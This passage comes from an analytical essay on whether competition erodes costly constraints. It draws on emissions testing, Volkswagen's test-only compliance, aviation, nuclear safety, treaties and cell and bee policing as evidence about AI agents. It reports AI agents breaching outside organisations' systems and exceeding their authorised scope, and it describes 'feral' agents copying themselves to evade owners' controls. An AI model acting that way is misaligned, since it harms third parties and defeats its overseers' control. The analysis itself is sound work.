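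Shleifer's account of corruption adds a reason why some violations stay hidden. Suppose an importer owes $1,000 in tariffs and pays an official $300 to record that nothing is due. Both gain, so neither has a reason to report the other. Competition spreads this kind of bribe, because the importer can use the $700 he saved to undercut honest competitors. If the official instead demands $300 on top of the tariff, the importer has a reason to complain.

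An honest company can also lose out to dishonest competitors even when honesty would be profitable in the long run. During the technology bubble, companies that inflated their earnings could raise money cheaply and buy other companies with overpriced shares. Shleifer points out that an honest competitor might be taken over before investors discovered the truth.

He doubts that persuasion can do much about this except among companies with profits to spare. Protesters could push Nike into refusing child labour because its brand earned it more than it needed to survive, but a small subcontractor has no such margin. He also expects regulation to work poorly where the state is weak. He is optimistic about the long run, because he expects competition to make societies richer and richer societies to pay more for ethical behaviour and enforcement. He argues from examples and offers no dataset showing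 how often competition has these effects.

The best data come from car emissions tests that private garages carry out for the government. A garage that passes a dirty car pleases the customer but breaks the law. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) analysed 28 million tests at more than 11,000 facilities in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*. Garages with more competitors passed a higher share of cars and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. The lost customers show that a strict garage risks losing business when it has competitors nearby, although the higher pass rates could in principle reflect cleaner cars.

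The government had given the garages the job of detecting drivers' violations, but competition for those drivers' business weakened the detection. In Shleifer's terms, this resembles the importer's bribe, because the garage and the driver both gain and the people who breathe the exhaust take no part in the transaction.

Laboratory experiments are less conclusive. *Competition and moral behavior* (Huber, Dreber and colleagues, 2023) collected 45 experimental designs from different researchers, all meant to test whether competition affects moral behaviour. The size of the effect varied between designs by substantially more than sampling error could explain. Two competent teams could study the same question and get different answers because they had set up the competition differently, so a single experiment of this kind is weak evidence.

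Theorists also disagree about whether competition erodes ethics. A supplier that cares about consequences can excuse a harmful sale by saying that a rival would have made it anyway, and some earlier models implied that perfect competition would destroy any impulse to do good. In *The Morality of Markets*, Dewatripont and Tirole (2023) conclude that intense competition generally does not crowd out this kind of ethics and leaves the behaviour of profitable suppliers unchanged, though it may lower the standards of not-for-profits and unusually ethical suppliers. In a model by Thanassoulis (2022), markets with many small firms are not vulnerable to misconduct if firms respond to new competitors by serving a niche, or if the ethical dilemma provokes an emotional response.

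A firm in a niche can presumably charge slightly more without losing its customers, which gives it the spare profit that Shleifer thinks ethics requires. The emotional response is another protection that a company could lose by replacing its employees with AI agents.

### Compliance only during the test

Officials, unlike a lenient garage, tested Volkswagen's cars properly, but the company's software reduced emissions only during the tests. According to a September 2015 notice to the company from the US Environmental Protection Agency, the affected diesel cars, from model years 2009 to 2015, emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the permitted level in normal driving.

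Volkswagen's official test results during those years made it look like a company that kept a costly constraint. The law had made violations unprofitable only in the laboratory, and the company obeyed it there. Buyers didn't prevent the violations on the road, because drivers can't see nitrogen oxides and suffer no more from them than anyone else on the street. The need for human accomplices didn't prevent them either, although engineers had to write the software and keep it working from one model to the next.

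Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference between Volkswagen's laboratory and road emissions by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments. This worked because the cars' software could not recognise the test. The case is evidence that when tests are predictable and customers can't see the harm, a large company will comply only while being tested, and that a fairly cheap change in the testing method can stop the practice.

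### Aviation and nuclear power

Boudry and Friederich cite airlines as one of two competitive industries that became safer over time. They note that airlines compete for passengers partly by publishing their safety records and investigating every accident thoroughly. They also mention better engineering and national and international regulation. After the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious failures in the airline's security, the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy.

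In aviation, customers, courts and regulators all push airlines toward safety. Passengers are both the customers and the people who die in a crash. A crash is impossible to hide, investigators can usually work out what went wrong, and courts can make the airline pay. Regulators also set a minimum standard for every airline, which passengers can't do. Suppose a safety check costs $5 a ticket. An airline that adopts it alone may lose passengers to a cheaper rival, but if every airline has to adopt it, none gains an advantage. Alchian's observation that success is relative helps explain why a rule can be expensive for an industry without putting any of its members at a disadvantage.

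Nuclear power is a more informative case because its customers put much less pressure on companies to make reactors safe. Someone who buys electricity usually can't tell which reactor it came from, and an accident mostly harms people who live near the plant, whether or not they buy its power. Some early critics predicted that competition to build cheap reactors would erode safety standards. Boudry and Friederich answer that nuclear energy has become one of the safest sources in deaths per unit of energy, even counting accidents, and that the estimated frequency of reactor core damage has fallen over the decades. Since buyers couldn't easily reward a safer reactor, regulation and the owners' fear of losing an expensive plant probably did more for safety than consumer choice.

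The constraint may have survived while harming the industry. Boudry and Friederich cite analysts who think that excessive safety rules have significantly hampered the development of nuclear energy, worsening air pollution and climate change. If they are right, reactors remained constrained while less constrained ways of generating electricity gained business that could have gone to nuclear power. Looking only at reactors would show no erosion of the constraint, but across electricity generation as a whole, selection would have favoured the less constrained competitor.

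We can't separate the contributions of customers, courts, regulators and engineers in either history, because all of them were at work at the same time. Boudry and Friederich also chose both cases, which are successes, to show that competition need not erode safety. The cases are enough to show that, but not how often competition does erode safety.

Boudry and Friederich concede that AI will be harder to regulate than nuclear technology. A nuclear regulator can concentrate on well-understood failures, such as a meltdown after a loss of coolant, and on a few critical steps towards a weapon, such as enriching uranium. AI systems could do harm in far more ways, including some that nobody has thought of. They reply that widely used AI would also be tested many times against many different standards, none of which would reward selfishness. That seems right for selfishness in their sense, but wide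 use also creates more situations in which breaking the law is profitable and nobody has thought to check.

### Promises and pauses at AI companies

AI companies have made costly promises while competing intensely. In February 2026, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under its new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Transformer titled its article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses*.

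Within six months, companies were voluntarily pausing work again. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). Anthropic, whose models had also breached outside organisations during tests, wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external evaluations of its models' hacking abilities and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. In September OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models after further incidents and, according to the Associated Press, said it would resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported the same month that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not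 reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

A defender of the evolutionary argument can point to the dropped pledge. Anthropic had promised more than the law required, nobody outside the company could enforce the promise, and the company explicitly tied the change to its competitors' position. Dropping the pledge is also what one would expect, under Dewatripont and Tirole's exception, from a supplier whose standards were higher than the market's.

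A critic can answer by pointing to the pauses, which delayed valuable products in one of the most competitive industries in the world. But the pauses also served the companies' interests. An agent that ignores the limits of its task is a bad product, and a company whose agents break into other companies' computers risks lawsuits and new legislation. Two leading competitors also paused some work in the same summer, so neither fell as far behind the other as it would have by pausing alone. The pauses look more like an airline's response to a crash than like the open-ended pledge Anthropic gave up, which would have applied before any accident.

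The September pause may be a harder test if it lasts long enough for customers to move to OpenAI's rivals. Companies could reduce that risk by all accepting the same limits. On 29 September six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that provides for internal controls and an external auditor, the Associated Press reported. If each company can choose and pay its own auditor, the auditors will be in much the same position as the emissions garages, and a strict one may lose clients.

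### Companies as evidence about AI agents

The cases differ less in how fierce the competition was than in who could notice a violation and do something about it.

| Constraint | Who gains from a violation | Who can notice and respond | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline safety | The airline | Passengers, courts, regulators | Standards rose |
| Reactor safety | The operator | Mainly regulators | Standards rose |
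| Strict emissions tests | The garage and the driver | Hardly anyone | Leniency was greater where garages had more competitors |
| Volkswagen's emissions limit | The manufacturer | Regulators, but only in the laboratory | The company complied during tests |
| Anthropic's pledge to pause | The company | Anyone could notice, but nobody could enforce it | The company dropped it |

Weak selection can't explain this pattern by itself. Airlines faced strong competition and became safer, while the garages became more lenient as their competitors multiplied. Where costly constraints have lasted under competitive pressure, either the customers were among the people the constraint protected or a regulator could detect violations and hold every competitor to the same rule. These cases are better evidence for a critic of the evolutionary argument than the fact that most companies obey most laws, because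 they rule out the reply that competition hasn't had time to work.

It also limits what the critic can claim. Many AI agents will do work in which a violation benefits the client and harms a stranger, such as preparing tax returns, negotiating prices or applying for permits. An agent in such a job is in the garage's position. Its owner could be fined for a violation, but has reason to expect that neither the client nor the agent will report one. The record of companies suggests that competition would make these agents more willing to commit such violations, even if it also made them more honest with their own clients.

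Defenders can also cite the mines. Some of companies' good behaviour probably does come from slack, such as comfortable margins, high transport costs or practices that rivals can't easily see and copy. Nobody has measured how much. Critics who cite companies as evidence would therefore do best to choose constraints that have lasted in markets with thin margins and close rivals, and to check compliance with something other than the official test.

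## Why states keep some treaties and leave others

Governments keep signing treaties even though no world government punishes states as courts and inspectors punish companies. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) cites a count of more than 10,000 treaties and other international agreements that the United States made between 1789 and 1979. If burdensome constraints survived only where an authority enforced them, treaties should be among the first to disappear. But a critic of the evolutionary argument can use treaties as evidence only if selection among states is strong and the treaties they keep put them at a disadvantage.

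### Selection among states

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz thought the international system selects among states much as a market selects among companies. Mearsheimer (2009), in *Reckless States and Realism*, explains that Waltz disliked assuming that governments are rational and relied on selection instead. States that adopt successful practices tend to rise, and others fall behind. Waltz expected governments to ignore the balance of power quite often, for example by failing to arm when a rival does, and expected them to suffer as a result. As with Alchian's travellers leaving Chicago, the survivors can look far-sighted even if none of them planned well.

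If this selection works through the death of states, its strength depends on how often they die. Fazal notes in *State Death* (2007) that nearly half of the states on the map in 1816 no longer exist. She counts a state as dead when it formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state. In her essay *The Return of Conquest?* (2022), she writes that a state disappeared every three years on average between 1816 and 1945, or about 43 in all. The world had roughly a third as many states then as now. If there were about 65, one in 195 died each year. By coincidence, bankruptcy and liquidation removed large American companies at almost the same rate.

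Selection at that rate is slow. Suppose 99 per cent of states keep their treaties and die at the historical rate, while the other 1 per cent break them and never die. If new states keep or break treaties in the same proportions as existing ones, the treaty-breakers would take about 890 years to make up half of all states.

Even this overstates the pressure, because many states died for reasons unrelated to their conduct. Buffer states, those between two rivals, were significantly more likely to die, and a country can't easily escape that position by breaking its promises. Power offered surprisingly little protection. Lemke (2025), in *How States Die*, also finds that states that won conflicts did not tend to survive longer, although the Peace Research Institute Oslo notes in a review that defeat does raise the risk of death.

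After 1945, violent state death almost stopped. At the pre-1945 rate, a world of 195 states would lose one every year. Fazal attributes the decline to a norm against conquest that the United States supported. When Iraq seized Kuwait in 1990, a large military coalition drove it out, and Fazal argues in *Putin is breaking 70 years of norms by invading Ukraine* that this response strengthened the norm. States can therefore punish each other without a world government, at least when a powerful state is willing to lead.

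The norm requires any state strong enough to conquer its neighbours to give up what it could gain by doing so. It also protects weak or badly governed states from the selection that Waltz described. According to PRIO's review, the norm seems to have lowered death rates less for recognised states than for territorial contenders, which are groups that control territory, whether or not they are recognised as states. Lemke's findings, according to the review, are more consistent with a society of states that follow rules than with realism, Waltz's tradition.

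The protection may not last. In *Conquests Are Back*, Fazal (2025) describes the norm as a crumbling pillar of the international order, citing Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. But since 1945 very few states have died for any reason that a treaty could have affected, so the survival of treaties in this period is weak evidence about whether constraints survive strong selection. Waltz's selection could still work through losses of wealth, territory or influence, but it would then depend largely on governments noticing what had gone wrong and changing their policies.

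### Whether kept treaties are costly

A state can keep every treaty it signs by signing only treaties that require very little. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) gives the example of a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed her district's orchestras. She counts their mistakes at concerts and finds no more than in a district that made no cuts. But the orchestras may have switched to easier music. Counting treaty violations is misleading in the same way if we ignore how demanding the treaties were.

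Downs and his co-authors measure a treaty's "depth of cooperation", in practice, by how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. If a country planned to build 100 missiles, a treaty that allows 95 is shallow and one that allows 20 is deep. States have little reason to cheat on a shallow treaty, so it needs little enforcement. High compliance with shallow treaties therefore doesn't show that states would keep deep ones.

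A simple calculation shows why depth and enforcement go together. Let G be what a state gains by breaking a treaty once, and B what it loses in each year that the other side withdraws cooperation in response. Let δ be the weight the state gives to next year compared with this year. The threat of T years without cooperation deters the violation if

G < B(δ + δ² + … + δᵀ).

With δ at 0.95, two years of retaliation outweigh a gain of up to 1.85 times B, and permanent retaliation outweighs a gain of up to 19 times B. If the gain is larger than that, withdrawing cooperation cannot outweigh it, even permanently.

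Downs and colleagues use the same weight in a more detailed model of two countries that would each charge a 100 per cent tariff without a treaty. Two periods of retaliation are enough to support a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent. Deeper cuts raise the temptation to cheat faster than they raise the treaty's benefits. Even permanent retaliation can't support a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

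Many famous arms control agreements were shallow by this measure. The interim agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks froze the number of launchers for long-range land-based missiles. The United States was not building any, and the Soviet Union could finish those it had begun. The limits from the second round allowed each side to increase its nuclear weapons by 50 to 70 per cent, close to what both had planned.

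The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, may be another example. Downs and his co-authors cite research suggesting that it mostly codified cuts that polluters were already prepared to make, and they note that most of the reductions came before countries ratified it. A treaty can also fail at its purpose even when every member complies. Chayes and Chayes mention that members of the international whaling convention fully respected its quotas, but whale populations crashed because the quotas were too high.

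Some deep treaties worked without formal penalties. The START agreement cut the nuclear delivery vehicles it covered by about 30 per cent and warheads by 40 per cent, and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty eliminated a class of missiles. Downs and his co-authors accept that these may be real exceptions, but suggest that the treaties look deeper than they were because the Soviet political system was disappearing. This explanation fits START better than the INF Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1987, four years before the Soviet Union dissolved. The INF Treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a missile the treaty banned.

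Most treaties that states keep are weak evidence for the parity objection, because they change almost nothing about what states do and so place little burden on them. A critic who cites states needs examples of treaties that required large changes and that states still kept.

### Norms and management

Chayes and Chayes treat compliance as a problem of managing a relationship rather than deterring cheating. They think states generally tend to keep their agreements, but they don't claim to have measured this and doubt that anyone could, because there is no obvious way to count compliance. For example, Iraq invaded Iran and Kuwait but not Turkey or Jordan, and nobody knows how many acts of compliance its restraint towards those two should count as. The realist claim that states keep treaties only when it suits them is equally hard to test, since an observer can always find some interest that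 compliance served. Critics of the evolutionary argument have a problem too, because without a way to count compliance they can't point to a high percentage of treaties kept.

Chayes and Chayes give three reasons to expect states to comply with treaties. Governments have limited time, so officials usually follow an existing rule instead of repeatedly reconsidering whether to break it. Treaties also reflect the interests of the states that negotiated them, and long negotiations can change what a government thinks its interests are. Finally, officials generally believe that states should keep their promises.

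They illustrate the effect of a promise with the treaty that limited missile defences in the United States and the Soviet Union. Without the treaty, a new Soviet defence system would have led the United States to build its own or make some other military move. With the treaty in force, building the same system would have provoked a hostile reaction on every issue and damaged cooperation for years. This shows that a treaty can matter even if nobody can formally enforce it. But a hostile reaction is also a punishment, and the Downs model allows for punishment by individual states, so the two sides disagree partly about what to call enforcement.

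Scholars disagree about what to do when states break treaties. The managerial school, as Downs and his co-authors call scholars like Chayes and Chayes, mostly blames breaches on unclear wording, a lack of money or expertise, and changes outside a government's control. It recommends technical help, better ways to settle disputes and more openness about what each state is doing. It considers sanctions expensive, hard to organise and often ineffective.

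Oil tankers are a good test because both sides cite them as support. From 1954 to 1978, an international regime limited the oil that tankers could discharge at sea, but discharges remained three to thirty times the legal limit. The regime then began requiring tankers to carry ballast water in separate tanks, so they no longer had to pump oily water overboard. The tanks were expensive and reduced the cargo a ship could carry, but compliance became almost perfect.

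The new rule made violations easy to see, as the managerial school would recommend, because inspectors can't watch a ship in mid-ocean but can check it for a tank in port. Ports could also detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day, far more than the typical fine. Without the threat of detention, owners would still have had a strong reason to avoid buying the tanks, and ports could have made little use of that threat if they couldn't tell which ships to detain. The case is the best evidence here that a costly international rule can last without a world government. It worked because ships have to enter ports, where individual states can stop them.

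Downs and his co-authors also concede that changes in technology, prices, domestic politics and ideas have done more for international cooperation than dispute resolution and enforcement combined. Such changes alter what states would do without a treaty, so they can make a deep treaty shallow or a shallow one deep.

### The ban on chemical weapons

The ban on chemical weapons is one of the most successful treaties that seem to require large changes from their members. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited their use in war, but many states kept the right to retaliate in kind. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, also prohibits making and possessing chemical weapons and requires members to destroy their stocks. It has 193 members, including the United States, Russia and China. In July 2023 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which inspects members under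 the convention, confirmed that they had destroyed all their declared stocks, more than 72,000 tonnes.

Destroying the weapons was slow and expensive. The United States missed its extended deadline of 2012 by eleven years because safe destruction was technically difficult and local communities objected to some of the methods. This fits the managerial account well, since the delay didn't come from any wish to keep the weapons.

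The large powers probably gave up less military advantage than the tonnage suggests, at least for wars between well-equipped armies. Gas is unreliable in wind and rain, and troops with masks and protective suits can fight through it. Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the old American stockpile in 1985, eight years before the convention opened for signature, although the United States was then preparing to make a newer type of chemical weapon.

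The violations support this reading. In the 1980s, before the convention existed, Iraq used gas against Iranian troops and Kurdish civilians. Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus and an American threat of air strikes. International investigators later found that its air force had used sarin and chlorine after Syria joined. Both governments used gas mainly against people who had poor protection and couldn't reply in kind, which made gas most useful and retaliation least likely.

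Other members punished Syria inconsistently. The United States struck Syrian targets in 2017 and again, with Britain and France, in 2018. In 2021 the convention's members suspended some of Syria's rights, including its vote. Britain has also accused Russia of using a nerve agent in Salisbury in 2018, and the United States has accused it of using a choking agent in Ukraine. Russia denies both accusations. Despite these cases, no member has left the convention, and no government openly defends the use of chemical weapons. The ban has lasted, but states have broken it when they expected to gain and escape serious punishment.

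### Leaving the mine treaty

The 1997 Ottawa Convention bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person comes near or touches them. More than 160 states joined it, but Russia, China and the United States did not. Campaigners had persuaded many governments that the mines killed and maimed too many civilians, often long after a war had ended.

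On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the treaty. They said that military threats to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had significantly increased, and that their countries needed more freedom to choose how to defend their territory. On 1 April Finland announced that it also planned to withdraw because of the threat from Russia. Withdrawal takes effect six months after a state gives formal notice. It took effect for the three Baltic states on 27 December 2025, for Finland on 10 January 2026 and for Poland on 20 February 2026.

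The treaty's depth increased even though its text stayed the same. In 2012, when Finland and Poland joined, a land war with Russia seemed remote to most European governments, so giving up mines was a comparatively small sacrifice. Finland later destroyed about a million of them. After 2022, these governments saw how much mines could slow an advancing army in Ukraine. They would now have wanted mines if there were no treaty, so complying with it meant a much larger sacrifice.

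Russia, the state the five governments feared, had also never accepted the ban on mines, so their leaving the treaty released Russia from nothing. If one of them broke the chemical weapons ban, by contrast, it would weaken a rule that also binds Russia. Leaving the mine treaty risked mainly criticism from allies and campaigners. Fear of invasion also makes the loss of future cooperation a weaker deterrent. If a government doubts that it will be around to enjoy later benefits, and δ in the earlier inequality falls from 0.95 to 0.5 as a result, even permanent retaliation outweighs a gain of only B, instead of 19B.

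One of the treaty's safeguards may have encouraged states to leave early. If a state is at war when its six months' notice ends, its withdrawal doesn't take effect until the war is over. The rule is meant to keep states bound when they are most tempted to use mines, but it gives a government that expects a war a reason to leave beforehand. Ukraine, already at war, couldn't leave this way and announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty instead. The treaty has no provision for suspension, and other members have objected.

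Norway also borders Russia and belongs to NATO, but it decided to stay in the treaty. Governments weighed the threat against humanitarian concerns and their other means of defence. Chayes and Chayes would expect some governments to treat having made a promise as a reason to keep it. The five states that withdrew followed the treaty's rules by giving notice and waiting. A government with no regard for treaties might have laid mines in secret instead.

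### Adaptation without replacement

The same five countries existed before and after this episode, with different policies on mines. Their governments chose to adapt to a danger they foresaw, whereas selection by replacement changes a population because some members disappear or spread while others do not.

The Price equation separates change through selection from change within states. Six NATO members share a land border with Russia: Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania, Norway and Poland. Z is 1 for a state in the mine treaty and 0 for a state outside it. All six survived and none split, so each has a fitness of 1 and the selection term, Cov(Z, W), is zero. The term for change within states, E_W(ΔZ), is −5/6, because five of the six left the treaty. The share of these states in the treaty fell from 100 per cent to 17 per cent less than a year after the ministers' recommendation. In the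 earlier example, selection through state death took about 890 years to bring treaty-keepers down to half.

A defender of the evolutionary argument might answer that this is still selection, working through fear. The Soviet Union annexed Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in 1940, so their governments know that a state can cease to exist. Imitation can count as selection too, if governments copy policies that have helped other states do better. But none of the four ministers' countries had left the treaty when they made their recommendation, so the governments, including Finland's, were acting on a forecast rather than copying a success.

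Selection by replacement favours a policy only if it helps, but a government can drop a constraint because it wrongly believes that doing so will help. Even if mines do little to deter Russia, the treaty would still have lost five members. A government's choice is also easier to reverse, since these states can rejoin if the threat recedes, whereas a population that has lost a trait through selection can regain it only if a variant reintroduces it. Governments can also negotiate before acting, as the four ministers did, and could in principle negotiate a new limit.

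The parity objection therefore can't rely on the slow turnover of states and companies to keep constraints safe, since both can abandon a constraint without being replaced. Similarly, a company that runs AI agents and fears losing to a less scrupulous rival can rewrite their instructions, as Anthropic rewrote its own pledge to pause, before selection has removed a single agent. Constraints can thus erode faster than the number of generations in the two-type model would suggest.

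The withdrawals from the mine treaty also weaken the defender's use of treaties as examples. The evolutionary argument predicts erosion when some variants spread faster than others, but the mine treaty lost members without any such difference. Two other facts predict the withdrawals better. The five governments faced a serious threat from a state the treaty didn't bind, and they could leave with few consequences. Those facts could matter just as much to AI companies deciding whether to keep their agents under a shared limit, but Lewontin's conditions include neither of them.

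## How organisms keep costly constraints on their parts and signals

Nearly all of an animal's cells stop dividing when the body doesn't need more of them. A defender of the evolutionary argument can say that selection among many companies and states has been too weak to remove their constraints, but this explanation fails for cells. Cells mutate as they divide, their descendants inherit the mutations, and some divide faster than others, so they meet all of Lewontin's conditions. Selection among them can also be extremely fast. A human body has about 30 trillion cells, and a cell whose descendants all divided once a day would have more descendants than that after 45 days.

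Restraint also persists among separate animals. Most worker bees raise the queen's offspring instead of their own, and many animals signal their strength honestly even though a bluff might scare off a rival.

### Cells within a body

A cell that divides without limit gains an immediate advantage, but it may kill the body it lives in. *Cancer across the tree of life* describes cancer as cheating on the cooperation between cells. Complex multicellular life has evolved independently at least seven times, among animals, plants, fungi and algae, and each of these lineages needed a way to suppress cheats. According to *Principles of cooperation across systems*, healthy cells limit their own division, kill themselves when necessary, do specialised work, share resources and maintain their surroundings, and cancer cells may stop doing these things.

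Controlled cell death is the harshest of these constraints. When a cell's DNA breaks, molecules in the cell detect the damage and a protein called p53 builds up. p53 first stops the cell from dividing, which leaves time for repairs. If the damage is too severe, p53 helps activate enzymes that cut the cell apart from within, and other cells clear away the remains. Immune cells can also trigger controlled cell death in a cell that looks abnormal.

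Like Hendrycks's artificial conscience, p53 acts inside the thing it constrains, so a mutation in a cell can remove that cell's constraint. About half of human cancers have a mutation in the gene for p53. Bodies are safer because they have several safeguards. If three safeguards each failed independently in one cell in a million, a body of 30 trillion cells would have about a 1 in 33,000 chance of containing a cell in which all three had failed. The real chance is higher, because a cell that has lost one safeguard often multiplies, and any of its descendants can then lose another.

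Most animals also begin each generation from a single cell, the fertilised egg. Suppose instead that each new body grew from a clump of cells shed by many parents. Cheating cells that multiplied faster than restrained ones would take over, like the violators in the two-type model without enforcement. Selection between bodies couldn't oppose them, because every clump would contain much the same mixture and no body would do better than another.

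A body that grows from one cell consists entirely of cheats or entirely of restrained cells, apart from new mutations. If bodies made of cheats work badly and leave half as many offspring as healthy ones, the ratio of cheat bodies to healthy ones halves every generation. Their share then falls from 1 per cent to below 0.1 per cent in four generations.

The Price equation covers both cases if we treat bodies as the individuals. Z is the share of a body's cells that restrain themselves, and W is the body's relative number of offspring. Cov(Z, W) measures selection between bodies, which favours restraint, while E_W(ΔZ) includes selection among the cells inside each body, which works against it. Mixing cells from many parents reduces the covariance to almost nothing. Starting each body from a single cell removes most of E_W(ΔZ), because the cells of a new body have no inherited differences for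 selection to act on.

Bastiaans, Debets and Aanen (2016), in *Experimental evolution reveals that high relatedness protects multicellular cooperation from cheaters*, tested this with the mould *Neurospora crassa*. They let two variants evolve, one that could fuse with other individuals and one that couldn't. Cooperation stayed high in the lines that couldn't fuse but declined in every line that could, and the average spore yield of those lines fell to about a third. They had evolved cheating mutants, which put less into maintaining the organism but did well when they fused with cooperative neighbours.

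Results from a social amoeba are more mixed. When these amoebae starve, they gather into a stalk topped with spores, and the ones that form the stalk die. In *Cheating does not explain selective differences at high and low relatedness*, Saxer, Brock and colleagues (2010) mixed eight wild strains and kept populations at high or low relatedness for ten social generations. One strain took over all twelve high-relatedness populations, whereas three remained common at low relatedness, but cheating didn't explain the difference. *Parallel evolution of the G protein-coupled receptor GrlG*, however, describes amoebae of the same species that lost the ability to form these structures after evolving at low relatedness. Low relatedness therefore seems to allow cheats to spread, though they don't always do so within a few generations.

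### Cancers that outlive their hosts

A tumour can evolve for years inside one body, and its cells may become good at surviving drugs or evading the immune system. Those adaptations normally disappear when the host dies, so the next patient's cancer has to evolve from healthy cells again. But bodies pass their defences on to their offspring, so these have had hundreds of millions of years to improve. They are still imperfect, partly because most cancers develop after people have had children, when selection for better defences is weak. The International Agency for Research on Cancer estimates that about one person in five develops cancer.

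A few cancers have escaped this limit by spreading living cells from one animal to another. *Gene expression in soft-shell clam (Mya arenaria) transmissible cancer reveals survival mechanisms* identifies two barriers to this spread, reaching a new host and avoiding rejection by its immune system. Such cancers spread among Tasmanian devils through bites, among dogs through sex, and among at least ten species of clams, mussels and other bivalves through seawater. Bivalve cancer cells can survive in seawater for days or weeks, according to *Centuries of genome instability and evolution in soft-shell clam*.

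*The evolution of two transmissible cancers in Tasmanian devils* compares 119 tumour genomes and dates the two lineages to about 1986 and 2011. *Transcriptomics of mussel transmissible cancer MtrBTN2 suggests accumulation of multiple cancer traits* reports that some local devil populations have declined by as much as 80 per cent, and puts the origin of the transmissible cancer in dogs more than 4,000 years ago.

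The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey regards these cancers as new Darwinian populations that arose inside existing organisms. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), he adds that such a lineage need not remain harmful. In experiments with microbes, mutant cells that exploited a simple group could become the cells from which new groups grew.

Transmissible cancers, which spread from one animal to another, are a biological counterpart of feral AI. An agent that runs only on a company's own computers stops spreading when the company fails or shuts it down. If the agent can copy itself to other people's computers, its lineage can outlive the company, and traits that evolved to evade one owner's controls can help it evade the next owner's. Transmissible cancers are rare because of physical barriers and immune rejection, but software spreads between computers much more easily than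 a tumour spreads between dogs.

### Policing in the hive

Honeybee workers can't mate, but they have working ovaries and can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. A worker's relatedness to her own son is 0.5, while her relatedness to the queen's son, her brother, is only 0.25. Her relatedness to another worker's son depends on how many males the queen mated with. If there were *n* of them and each fathered the same number of workers, it is

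1/8 + 1/(4*n*).

A worker's relatedness to the queen's sons is 0.25. Her average relatedness to other workers' sons is 0.375 if the queen has one mate, so her genes do better if those sons replace the queen's. With ten mates it falls to 0.15, and her genes do better if the queen's sons survive. Honeybee queens mate with 10 to 20 males, so every worker stands to gain from destroying other workers' eggs as well as from laying her own.

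In 1989 Ratnieks and Visscher tested whether worker bees destroyed each other's eggs. They took queen-laid eggs from some colonies and worker-laid eggs from colonies that had lost their queen. As Ratnieks explains in *Male Production*, they used forceps to place both kinds in neighbouring cells of a comb, put the comb into another hive and checked it at intervals. Within an hour the bees had removed many of the worker-laid eggs and left the queen-laid ones. All 15 colonies in the study discriminated against the workers' eggs.

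Policing of this kind never fully stops violations. Visscher (1996), in *Reproductive conflict in honey bees*, used genetic markers to estimate that workers lay about 7 per cent of the male eggs in a colony with a queen. Only about one adult male in a thousand is a worker's son, which implies that a worker's egg survives about 1.3 per cent as often as a queen's. Only about one worker in ten thousand lays eggs, and the others may refrain either in response to policing or because they gain enough by helping relatives.

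Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2006) tried to separate these explanations by comparing the honeybee with nine species of wasp. They measured the effectiveness of policing as 1 minus the survival of worker-laid eggs relative to queen-laid eggs. If workers' eggs survive a tenth as often as queens' eggs, for example, policing is 90 per cent effective. They also dissected workers and counted those with active ovaries. Both figures vary widely, as the results for six of the ten species show.

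| Species | Effectiveness of policing | Workers with active ovaries, queen present | Workers with active ovaries, queen absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian paper wasp | 41.4% | 32.0% | 26.0% |
| Red wasp | 72.3% | 9.2% | 20.0% |
| Saxon wasp | 87.5% | 11.9% | 12.1% |
| European hornet | 98.0% | 2.8% | 11.6% |
| Honeybee | 98.4% | 0.07% | 36.4% |
| Common wasp | 100% | 1.0% | 29.7% |

Across all ten species, fewer workers reproduced where policing was more effective, with a correlation of −0.94. In colonies with a queen, Wenseleers and Ratnieks found that workers showed less restraint where they were more closely related, the opposite of what we would expect if they restrained themselves mainly to help close relatives. Closer kinship went with greater restraint only in colonies without a queen, where policing had stopped.

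Theory also predicts how many workers would lay eggs if nobody stopped them. Ratnieks and Wenseleers, in *Altruism in insect societies and beyond*, derive the proportion for a large colony, which simplifies to

(1 − *r*)/(1 + *r*),

where *r* is the relatedness among workers. For the honeybee *r* is 0.3 and the prediction is 54 per cent. The observed 36.4 per cent in colonies without a queen is much closer to that than the 0.07 per cent in colonies with one.

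This is strong evidence that policing works, although ten species is a small sample and colonies without a queen differ in other ways. A queenless colony raises a last batch of males before it dies, so its workers have more to gain by laying. Policing also doesn't always deter workers from laying. Saxon wasp colonies destroy about seven in eight of the worker-laid eggs that would otherwise survive, yet nearly 12 per cent of workers still have active ovaries. Policing usually destroys the egg but leaves the worker that laid it unharmed, so it deters her only if it is almost completely effective.

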